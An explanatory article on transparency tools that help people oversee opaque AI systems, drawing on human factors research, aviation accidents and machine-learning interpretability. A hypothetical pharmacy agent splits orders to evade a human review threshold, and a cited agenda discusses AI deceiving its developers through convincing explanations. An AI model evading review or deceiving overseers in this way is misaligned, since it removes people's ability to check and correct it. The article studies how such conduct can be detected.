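# High-level transparency tools: describing what an opaque AI system will do

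## What it means to describe an AI system at a high level

High-level transparency tools give the people who oversee an AI system a short, understandable account of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, leaving out most of the detail of how it computes its output. An overseer is a person or team responsible for deciding whether an AI system may act, continue or go into use, such as a safety team deciding whether to release a new model, a pilot supervising an autopilot, or a hospital manager who has handed a routine job to software. Research on the subject comes partly from the study of how people understand automation in general, and partly from engineers who build tools for machine-learning systems.

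### Why a trained model is opaque

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants software to reorder its stock. A programmer could write a rule by hand, such as ordering 300 more vials of an antibiotic when fewer than 200 remain. Anyone who doubted an order could look up the rule behind it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give the simplified example of an aircraft autopilot that follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it". People can review what the autopilot did and see which condition triggered each response.

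Now suppose the pharmacy uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. The agent consists of a language model (a neural network trained on a very large body of text) with access to the stock records and the suppliers' order forms. Its ordering behaviour comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules that a person wrote. During training, an automatic procedure adjusted these parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs scored well.

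Some learned parameters are easy to interpret. Rudner and Toner describe a small model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling, with one parameter for each, so a reader can see which counts for more. In a deep neural network, each parameter connects to many others, and none stands for a quantity such as "days until the next delivery". Rudner and Toner think the usual term, "black box", is not quite right, because researchers can look at every parameter and understand the arithmetic, but lack a way to connect millions or billions of values to the concepts people care about.

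The same difficulty applies to the numbers a network produces as it runs. A network processes an input in successive stages, called layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. When the pharmacy agent reads that a delivery is late, its activations carry that fact forward to the point where it chooses a quantity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls such lists of raw numbers "opaque to a human reader".

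### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

The word "transparency" has too many meanings to be useful without a definition. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven meanings used in writing on AI, ranging from telling consumers how a company collects their data to publishing what other scientists need to reproduce a result.

The important distinction for people who supervise machines is between two nearly opposite senses of transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that "seeing-through" transparency makes the automation seem to disappear. Someone who steers a remote robot through a good enough link, for example, feels in direct contact with the task. "Seeing-into" transparency makes the automation visible by showing the user what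 it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can follow from the choice between them. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which made pilots more likely to climb too steeply after take-off. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle. The designers presumed the software was fail-safe and let it work unseen. Neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned it. On two flights a faulty sensor triggered the software. The crews struggled against a system they could not understand, and both aircraft crashed.

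Skraaning and his co-authors think some automation need not be visible. For example, they see little reason to show drivers the workings of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of grip. They also expect that a radical version of the seeing-into approach would overload operators with information.

Oversight needs transparency in the seeing-into sense, since nobody can decide whether to stop a system they cannot see, but it does not require anyone to look at parameters. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on people and AI working together in military operations, adopts a definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". It lists the system's goals, plans, progress, confidence and possible errors among the information a human partner needs. Most of this information falls under the same three questions of what,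 why and what next, which an overseer can ask about a pharmacy agent as easily as about an autopilot.

### One agent at three levels

The pharmacy agent may place any order below £5,000 without approval. One evening it places two £4,800 orders for the same antibiotic with the same supplier. The chief pharmacist, who oversees the agent, wants to know what is going on.

Someone could go through several months of orders and describe the agent's behaviour for her. They might report that it reorders when about nine days' supply remains, roughly doubles an order if the supplier's last delivery came late, and splits large purchases into orders under £5,000. She would then know what the agent does and could predict much of what it will do next. She could apply the limit to a day's total instead of a single order, or require a signature whenever a supplier is running late. But she couldn't tell from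 the log why the agent splits its purchases. The supplier may cap the size of an order, or the agent may be avoiding human review, and the log would be the same in either case.

An account of the agent's internal state might show whether it was following a supplier's cap or avoiding review. The cap would call for no action, but an agent that avoids review should lose its permission to order until someone has investigated. An activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into words, could produce this text for the moment of the second order: "expects a shortage; keeping the amount below the level that a person would check". The text may be false, however. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of one such tool, warns that its explanations sometimes include details that were never in the input. A specific claim that is plausible but false is usually called a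 confabulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reads the explanations for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting a finding. A sensible pharmacist who saw this text would suspend the agent's permission to order, which causes her little trouble and is easy to reverse, and ask the developer to check.

The developer might then look for the mechanism. A mechanistic explanation sets out, step by step, how the network computes the output. Here it would identify which components pick up the £5,000 limit from the agent's instructions, at which layer that limit is combined with the planned quantity, and how it reduces the quantity. With this explanation, the developer could judge whether the same computation also acts on other limits, such as those for controlled drugs, and whether further training has removed it or only hidden its effects. The pharmacist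 could do little with the explanation directly. By Anthropic's account, even the partial tools that came before its verbalizer gave results that trained researchers had to interpret with care.

The accounts of behaviour and of internal state are both high-level descriptions. A high-level description is a short account of a system's behaviour, aims or state that uses terms the overseer already understands and leaves out the full mechanism. Skraaning and colleagues described a similar middle level for the nuclear industry. They expected that operators of future plants might have full comprehension of automation, minimal comprehension (the seeing-through case), or "attainable comprehension", where operators are given the means to form a simplified rationale for the actions of an otherwise opaque system. They found no design method aimed at this middle level, and thought it might be the level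 to develop.

Descriptions also differ in how much of the system they cover. The summary of several months of orders describes the agent as a whole, while the text about the second order covers one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these global and local interpretability. They suggest that global interpretability matters for scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local interpretability matters when someone needs a justification for a particular decision. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (2018), local explanations are also thought to be less overwhelming for novices. Neither kind can replace the other, because an accurate account of that one evening would not show the pharmacist whether the agent habitually avoids review, and a summary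 of its habits could be accurate and still easily leave out a rare and dangerous order.

The National Academies committee also distinguished real-time displays of what a system is doing from explanations, which give the reasons for an action afterward. It expected people working under time pressure to rely mainly on the displays, and expected explanations to help them later by improving their general understanding of the system. For example, the pharmacist on duty at night needs to see that the agent is about to order, but can usually wait until the monthly review to learn why.

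### Forward prediction

A description can read well and still teach the overseer nothing. Forward prediction tests for this by giving someone who has read a description of a system new inputs and asking them to predict what the system will do with each. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who set out the test in 2017, specified that the person must predict the system's actual output, whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model "simulatable" when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and many researchers call this property simulatability.

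Suppose (with invented numbers again) that the chief pharmacist predicts the agent's decision on each of 100 new orders. She gets 62 right without the description and 81 right with it. The description raises her accuracy by 19 percentage points and halves her errors, from 38 to 19.

The pharmacist's score of 81 with the description means little unless it is compared with her score of 62 without it. She knows her own stock, and on most nights the agent does the obvious thing, so she would predict many orders correctly with no help. Had she scored 80 beforehand, a final score of 81 would have shown that the description barely helped. Participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment could also predict a model's behaviour without explanations. After seeing only examples of its decisions, they correctly predicted about 63 per cent of its outputs on film reviews and about 71 per cent on personal records,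 where random guessing would score 50. They report that no earlier evaluation had included such a baseline.

Their design had three other safeguards, and each has a counterpart in the pharmacy:

- The cases that people predict must be different from the cases that the description covers. If the pharmacist has read an explanation of Tuesday's order, asking her about Tuesday's order tests only her memory.
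- Cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong should carry equal weight. Otherwise a pharmacist who always predicts the sensible order will score well without knowing anything about the agent.
- People must give an answer for every case, so that a description which covers only a few easy situations gains no advantage.

Forward prediction measures whether a description is useful, not whether it is true. If the pharmacist wrongly believes that the agent splits orders because of a supplier's cap, she will still predict split orders correctly. Faithfulness is the degree to which a description is true of the system and not merely plausible, and it needs separate tests.

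### The safety motive

The argument that people should understand an AI system before they rely on it is older than today's language models. Luke Muehlhauser summarised a common form of it in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an August 2013 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, he wrote, but inspecting it gives people further ways to check. Testing alone is weak because no one can list every situation in advance, a point that Doshi-Velez and Kim later made about safety as well. The problem, in Muehlhauser's summary, was that many of the most useful AI methods were also among the least transparent. Systems built on hand-written logical statements were easier to inspect than neural networks but much less widely used.

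Muehlhauser concluded that researchers could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods clearer. Developers have since built their most capable systems out of large neural networks, so the second option now matters more. He thought a system of 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a statistical network of 200 nodes, but he was not sure this would hold at 100,000, where it might be more useful to be able to query the system about what it "believes". He also asked how much of a system's transparency belongs to the system itself and how much to the interface through which people inspect it. High-level tools depend on the answer, since they leave the model unchanged and try to improve the interface.

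In their June 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger examined how AI might lead to human extinction and which research could lower the risk, though they judged that the systems of that time posed no such danger. They tied the argument to a specific accident, unrecognised misalignment, in which a team builds a system powerful enough to change the world irreversibly, overestimates how well its aims fit human interests, and deploys it. The system itself might cause this mistake by deceiving the team. Critch and Krueger argued that developers should understand a system's inner workings well enough to rule this out before deployment, especially because powerful systems will probably act too fast for people to watch them at all times.

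They wrote that the purpose of an explanation is "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them", because a system that learns to produce convincing explanations learns to deceive when it has made a mistake. They also worried that good tools might help engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and that the tools might then fail on the most powerful ones.

### Two strands of research

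The general-automation strand studies how people understand and supervise automated systems of any kind. It belongs mostly to human factors, a field with roots in engineering and psychology. Researchers typically give operators a simulated task from a setting such as drone control, aviation, driving or nuclear power, and vary how much information they get about what the automation is doing. They then measure the operators' performance, mental workload and situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. Several models of operator transparency describe what a display should contain. The research focuses on the person, and the automation is often simple or simulated.

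The machine-learning strand describes models that have already been trained. Some of its tools use only inputs and outputs. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near a single input. Other tools, including activation verbalizers, read the model's internal numbers. Skraaning and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers in explainable AI, the branch of computer science that had produced most such methods up to then, originally intended them for developers rather than users, although this was beginning to change. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months and into describing models at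 different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers may learn less from reading what a model writes.

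## The case for studying how people understand automation in general

Many human factors researchers would study the overseer before the inside of the machine. They point out that people have failed at supervising ships, paper mills, airliners and operating-theatre equipment in much the same ways, although these systems have little in common. If the failures come from the job of supervising, what researchers learn about that job should also apply to supervising a neural network. So researchers should find out what an overseer needs to know, and how to show it, before anyone builds tools to extract descriptions from one particular kind of model.

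### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The classic text is Bainbridge's five-page *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about control rooms in the process industries. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Mostly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

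Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

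She thought another problem was more serious. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, taking more variables into account and deciding faster. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept. The chief pharmacist is in this position with her ordering agent. She cannot recompute every order, but she can judge whether its general way of ordering is acceptable if someone describes it to her accurately.

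Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when an emergency comes. Operators also need time to get a sense of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in at once can't do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

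Some of her remedies are changes to the machine. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot find the step where the disagreement begins. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that corrects for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control.

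She was less confident in displays. Operators will not keep watching a screen for a failure that almost never happens, however well designed the screen is, and a display that is ideal for normal operation can hide the start of something abnormal. She also speculated that operators might not learn much about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Anyone who hopes that a good enough description will solve the problem of oversight has to answer these objections.

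### Machines that give no feedback

In February 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this incident to argue that the autopilot had done its job well but had given the crew too little information about what it was doing, and that the usual diagnosis of too much automation was wrong.

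The cognitive scientist Norman described a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. In both cases, the captain is no longer flying the aircraft. But a first officer who kept having to correct a pull to the right would probably mention it and wonder aloud about the cause, whereas the autopilot of the time corrected the pull without reporting it.

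He also described a real case in which a colleague's remark led the crew to find a problem. On another flight, fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot was quietly holding the unbalanced aircraft level. The second officer noticed that the gauge for one tank was falling although the engines were drawing from a different tank. He did not know why, but he mentioned it, and that was enough to start the search. The captain sent him to look at the wing, saw that the control wheel had turned to one side, and discovered that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. This favours short descriptions in ordinary terms, since the crew did not need to know how the autopilot computed its corrections.

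Norman's evidence that the problem is general comes from a crash without automation, in which a silent human colleague left the crew as badly informed as a silent autopilot would have. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed short of an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain, who had probably become incapacitated during the approach. The first officer had called out that they were too low and received no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study of the same situation, captains feigned subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

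In the engine and fuel cases, the information was in principle available, because the autopilot moved the same control wheel that the pilots use. When Norman took part in a re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the accident report. One informal run is weak evidence, but it fits Norman's claim that feedback has to get a busy person's attention, not just be present in the cockpit.

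Norman thought designers understandably left feedback out because the automation does not need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished once the aircraft stays level. He admitted that he did not know how to supply the missing feedback. Any competent programmer could write a warning for rising rudder correction or for this particular kind of fuel loss, but the next incident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. A general solution would need a machine that could monitor its own monitoring and raise concerns as a good colleague does, without nagging. He wrote that existing attempts tended to irritate as much as they informed. He recommended making automation either less intelligent or considerably more so, because the level in between was dangerous.

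### Software with many modes

By the early 1990s airliners had flight management systems, which could fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. These systems had many modes, or settings that change how the automation behaves and what a given input does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways for pilots to change altitude. They called a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what such a system does "mode awareness". It is close to forward prediction, except that the pilot has to do it under time pressure while flying.

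A crash at Bangalore in 1990 showed what can happen when pilots lose track of the automation's mode. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously entered, which also switched the aircraft into open descent mode. In this mode the engines idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. To hold its speed without power, the aircraft descended far too steeply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude and so had no reason to expect a change of mode. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle and prevent the crash.

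Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission designed to show how common gaps in understanding the automation were. During an aborted take-off, 65 per cent of them did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and so failed to disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach at once to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 also thought at least one inappropriate method would work. Some pilots could describe the throttle settings correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time.

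The researchers packed the mission with rare and awkward moments, so their figures do not show how often such errors happen on ordinary flights. They do show that professional pilots can hold false beliefs about software whose every rule its engineers wrote down. Sarter and Woods blamed two things: faulty mental models, which training had not corrected, and displays that left pilots to work out the automation's behaviour from scattered indications. They quoted Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, who said that the three commonest questions on a highly automated flight deck were what it is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Transparency in the seeing-into sense tries to answer the same three questions. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how the crew got into the present mode, and it supplied the title of their later journal article, *How in the World Did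 We Ever Get into That Mode?*

They wanted designers to reduce the number of modes where possible. Where designers could not, they wanted displays to show the system's past and projected behaviour, including changes it might make without an instruction from the pilot.

### Trust that matches the machine

An overseer who only partly understands a system has to decide how far to rely on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people make that decision, drawing on studies of trust between people as well as trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust matters most when nobody can understand the automation completely, as is usually the case when overseeing a large neural network.

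People can trust too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills did the reverse and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can actually do. They add two finer requirements:

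- Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. A pharmacist whose confidence barely changes when her agent's error rate triples has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. She might rely on the agent for routine antibiotics but not for controlled drugs, or not during a supplier's strike.

They argued that to reach this state, people need to know how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. To explain how a system works, they recommended showing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, or simplifying the algorithm.

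Their most useful warning for anyone who builds descriptions is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, because a design can easily increase trust without making it more appropriate. In studies they reviewed, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots became more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, though neither addition affected whether the content was right. A fluent paragraph about an AI system's reasoning could increase trust in the same way.

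Lee and See also distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose abilities people can judge. The best-performing algorithm may be too complex for anyone to judge. They suggested that a simpler and less capable system might therefore do better in practice in some circumstances, because people would know when to rely on it. They left open how far good displays and training could remove the need to choose between performance and trustability.

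### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, whose research on situation awareness underlies much of this work, described a general problem in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that she called the automation conundrum. As designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they become less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

Suppose the pharmacist reviews 20 of the agent's orders a day and one order in 20 is wrong. She encounters an error about once a day, stays alert, and catches nine out of ten. Over 2,000 orders the agent makes 100 mistakes and she misses ten. The developer then improves the agent until only one order in 2,000 is wrong. She now encounters an error about once in 100 working days, so she has stopped reading closely and misses it. The pharmacy is still better off, with one uncaught mistake instead of ten.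 But her review now adds almost nothing, and if the remaining mistake is catastrophic, the hospital has only the agent itself to prevent it.

Experiments that Lee and See reviewed support this pattern. People who monitored highly reliable automation alongside other tasks often missed its failures, and this held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. People whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. In another experiment, participants took back an engine-monitoring task for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at noticing when the automation failed. If attention and practice matter this much, even an accurate description of an AI system will not restore oversight when nobody reads it closely.

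### Two models of what to show

The best-known attempt to specify what a display should show came from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defined transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Its model, usually shortened to SAT, has one level for each part of situation awareness. As Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise it, Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 its projection of future outcomes. Designers who use the model commonly show the agent's goals at Level 1 and the uncertainty of its projections at Level 3.

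Suppose one person supervises four drones searching the sea for a missing fishing boat. Drone 3 should be searching sector C, but it heads for sector D. On an ordinary map, the supervisor sees only a dot leaving its area, and the cause could be a fault, a strong wind or a decision.

A Level 1 display would read: "Drone 3 moving to sector D. Plan: search for 20 minutes, then return. Battery 50 per cent." She now knows the move is deliberate and what the drone should do next. If it turns for home after five minutes, she will know something has changed.

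Level 2 adds the reason: "Drone 1 detected a heat source drifting towards D. Drone 3 is the nearest drone with a thermal camera. Factors used: distance, current, camera type." She knows that a ferry crosses sector D at this hour, and ferry timetables are not among the factors listed, so she radios the ferry to ask for its position before she gives up the search of sector C. The National Academies committee noted that showing which aspects of a situation a system has included lets people see the system's limits and biases.

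The ferry turns out to be elsewhere, so she lets the drone continue. She knows the reason for the flight, but not whether the drone will get back. Level 3 adds the projection "Expected battery on landing 8 per cent, or 2 per cent if the headwind strengthens." The drone uses about one percentage point of battery a minute and needs 10 minutes to reach D, 20 to search and 12 to return, which leaves 8 of its 50 points. A stronger headwind would add six minutes to the return. Given only the expected figure, she would have accepted the 8 per cent margin, but the range shows her that it might fall to 2 per cent. She cuts the search to 10 minutes, so that the drone will land with 18 per cent in the expected case and 12 per cent if the headwind strengthens.

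SAT has been the most popular model in transparency experiments, and Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators in their own studies performed better as the agents became more transparent. But according to van de Merwe and colleagues, an earlier review found that experimenters disagreed about which information belongs at which level of the model. For example, the National Academies report attributes uncertainty to unreliable sensors, the way a system classifies what it senses, and forecasts, so a designer could reasonably show it at every level.

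Joseph Lyons's 2013 model, the main alternative, has two parts. The robot-to-human part covers what the person needs to know about the machine: its purpose, its task, how it analyses a situation, and conditions in the environment that may limit it. The robot-of-human part covers the information the machine has about the person, including who is responsible for which task and whether the person is overloaded. In the drone example, the robot-to-human part would give the supervisor much the same information as the SAT display, plus a warning that fog is degrading the thermal cameras. Under the robot-of-human part, the system would detect that she has taken manual control of Drone 2 and hold back routine messages about the others until she has finished.

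SAT in its basic form has no counterpart to this second half, which deals with Norman's complaint about machines that interrupt like a back-seat driver. The second half also carries a risk that Bainbridge had pointed out 30 years earlier. When a colleague proposed that computers should detect an operator's way of working and change the displays to suit it, she replied that nobody knew how much changes outside the operators' control would confuse them.

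Both models specify what the overseer should see but not where the information comes from. For the drones this is a modest problem if engineers wrote the planning software, because the program can report which factors it used. A trained neural network has no such list to report. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, acknowledged that learning algorithms have no rules to provide, though researchers can sometimes extract some, and that developers may change a system every day or week. She took this as a reason for more work on transparency, since an operator's training may not hold after the system changes. Her argument shows that overseers need a Level 2 display, but not that anyone can fill one truthfully for a neural network. The general-automation strand depends on engineers to supply that information.

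### The Boeing 737 MAX

Endsley gave that presentation at the October 2019 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's main professional body, and closed with the example of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS, the software that pushed their noses down, out of the pilots' manual and training.

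The earlier complaints all apply to MCAS. As with Norman's autopilot, its makers gave the crew no running account of what it was doing. It also acted without instruction from the pilots, which Sarter and Woods had identified as a growing source of confusion. An SAT display would have needed only three short lines to show that the software was lowering the nose, that it was responding to a steep angle reported by one sensor, and that it would lower the nose again while that reading lasted. Endsley's slide set MCAS beside an alert that the aircraft's angle sensors disagree. With both the display and the alert, a crew would have had grounds to suspect the sensor.

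William Clancey worked in the 1970s on MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its conclusions by citing the data and rules behind them. But at the same meeting, he said that adding an explanation module to the 737 MAX would not have prevented the crashes (Clancey, 2019). He blamed the methods that manufacturers and the US aviation regulator used for design, certification and training, which had not revealed how a new piece of automation in an existing aircraft would interact with its pilots in practice.

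This claim is persuasive, although nobody can test a claim about what would have prevented an accident. An explanation facility answers questions, and pilots cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. The pilots also had very little time. Endsley's real-time display avoids that objection because it would have appeared without a request. But it does not answer Clancey's wider point that somebody has to decide to build the display, and that the organisations involved had not recognised that pilots needed one.

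### What engineers get wrong

Clancey believed that the most important failures were now happening during research and development rather than in operation. He thought engineers treated explanation as a component they could attach to a finished model, when the right explanation depends on the work being done. Someone who has to act within seconds needs a different explanation from a planner who has weeks. He recommended trying prototypes with people to find out what they need, and simulating the whole workplace, as he had done at NASA, by modeling both the machinery and what people actually do.

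Endsley criticized explainable AI for often giving reasons only after the event. An operator also has to know whether the system can handle the present situation and the next one, and whether to intervene. Norman had already explained why engineers overlook such needs, and he later found the makers of automated cars repeating the mistake. He objected to rules that require a trained driver to supervise a car that nearly always drives well, since automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". According to an article from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, such mistakes recur partly because earlier knowledge is lost. A generation of aviation research fell out of use as the field moved from automation to autonomy, according to the article, and a third of the engineering workforce had retired or soon would.

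The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to the now common arrangement in which AI agents do white-collar work while a person watches, ready to step in. The resemblance is close, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* to see which findings would carry over to automated business processes. They found several effects that plausibly do, such as people expecting too much of a system, blaming it when it fails, and gradually forgetting how the underlying process works. They also cautioned that the research mostly concerns hands-on control tasks, often in emergencies, so its findings do not transfer directly to an office. The pharmacy agent is closer to an automated business process than to a cockpit, and the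 pharmacist usually has hours to act, whereas a pilot has seconds.

The fullest recent restatement of this case is *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society submitted in 2025. The society draws 11 recommendations from four decades of automation research. It recommends that AI systems in safety-critical use show, while they operate, how well they can handle current and upcoming situations, how reliable their data are, and how confident they are. It also recommends that developers retrain operators after each software update, and that developers be liable for how their systems perform, because users often cannot know a system's limits. The society would require systems to be able to explain their actions, but it does not say how developers should make opaque models do this.

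Developers can already follow its recommendation on testing. Before a system goes into safety-critical use, representative users should show in realistic conditions that they can notice when it is performing badly and take over in time to prevent an accident, even when they are distracted or inattentive. For the pharmacy, that would mean slipping faulty orders into an ordinary busy week and counting how many the pharmacist stops.

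## The case for describing a system from its behaviour

Human factors researchers work out what an overseer needs to know and leave engineers to supply it. Some engineers do this by recording and summarising what the system does, without examining the model's internals. In their view, the chief pharmacist needs to know how her agent places orders, and she can learn that from several months of orders, regardless of what happened inside the network.

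Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley and co-founder of the research lab Transluce, said in an interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, that people want to know what models will do, but developers release them into settings too open-ended to anticipate. No person could read enough of the resulting conversations, but language models can read them at scale and report what they find in ordinary words. Steinhardt studies models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

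### Choosing which moments to show

Engineers were summarising systems' behaviour before language models could read records of it. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) looked at how to introduce a person to an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car, through a few short clips. They wanted clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most. Someone who watches the car from the beginning may see an hour of traffic jam and give up, and clips picked at random mostly show common situations.

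They worked with agents that learn from rewards. For each action open to it, such an agent estimates the total reward that will follow, a number known as a Q-value. Amir and Amir scored the importance of a situation *s* as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values among the possible actions *a*:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and expects 1,510 points if it goes left and 1,500 if it goes right, so the importance is 10. Later it reaches a junction with a ghost just below. It expects 1,400 points for left, 1,350 for right, 1,380 for up and 200 for down, so the importance is 1,200. A summary with room for one clip will show the junction.

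HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important situations, showing the moves before and after each one so that viewers could follow the agent's play. Forty people watched summaries of Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose which should play for them, earning a small bonus for each correct choice. Their odds of picking the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people in what should have been the easiest comparison, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

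People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspected that viewers could not tell what a short summary had left out. They also noticed that a summary becomes repetitive when the most important situations look alike. A variant of the program compares each new situation only with the clip it most resembles and keeps the more important of the two. This helped another 48 people tell apart the two agents closest in skill.

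HIGHLIGHTS relies on Q-values from inside the agent, so it is not a purely behavioural method, and it can miss important situations when those values are wrong. If a badly trained car's Q-values predict about the same reward for every action at the edge of a cliff, the importance is close to zero and the summary omits the clip an overseer would most want to see. Amir and Amir proposed pooling the estimates of several agents. They also thought that someone choosing between two agents might learn more from situations where they act differently, and *I Don't Think So* (2021) pursues that idea.

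### Copying an opaque model in a readable form

Another older approach is to train a simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the complicated one, and then read the surrogate. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 50. They only needed to give the opaque model inputs and see its outputs.

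The procedure starts with a tree that gives every patient the same answer. The program generates realistic new patients, gets the opaque model's answer for each, and finds the question that best separates patients with different answers. That question becomes the first branch. The program then generates patients who belong on one side of the branch, for example only those over 50, and finds the best question to ask about them. It continues until the tree reaches a chosen size. Each further branch adds a condition, and very few of the 404 patients in the diabetes training data would satisfy six conditions at once, so the program has to generate new ones.

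Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches the model. As in forward prediction, reproducing the model's mistakes counts as success. On data about prostate cancer, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) scored 0.75 at its task, where 1 is perfect. The extracted tree scored 0.90 at reproducing the forest's answers. In a study, 46 graduate students who knew machine learning understood the trees at least as well as other formats. The trees also exposed a confusion of cause and effect in the diabetes model, which a physician confirmed.

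A surrogate is better understood as a compact prediction of what a model will do than as a description of its actual procedure. The researchers who extracted decision trees from a diabetes model believed that a copy with high fidelity "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". But when they extracted ten trees from that model, on average only 67 per cent of the corresponding questions in any two trees were identical, even with a very large number of generated patients, so the trees cannot all be the model's actual procedure.

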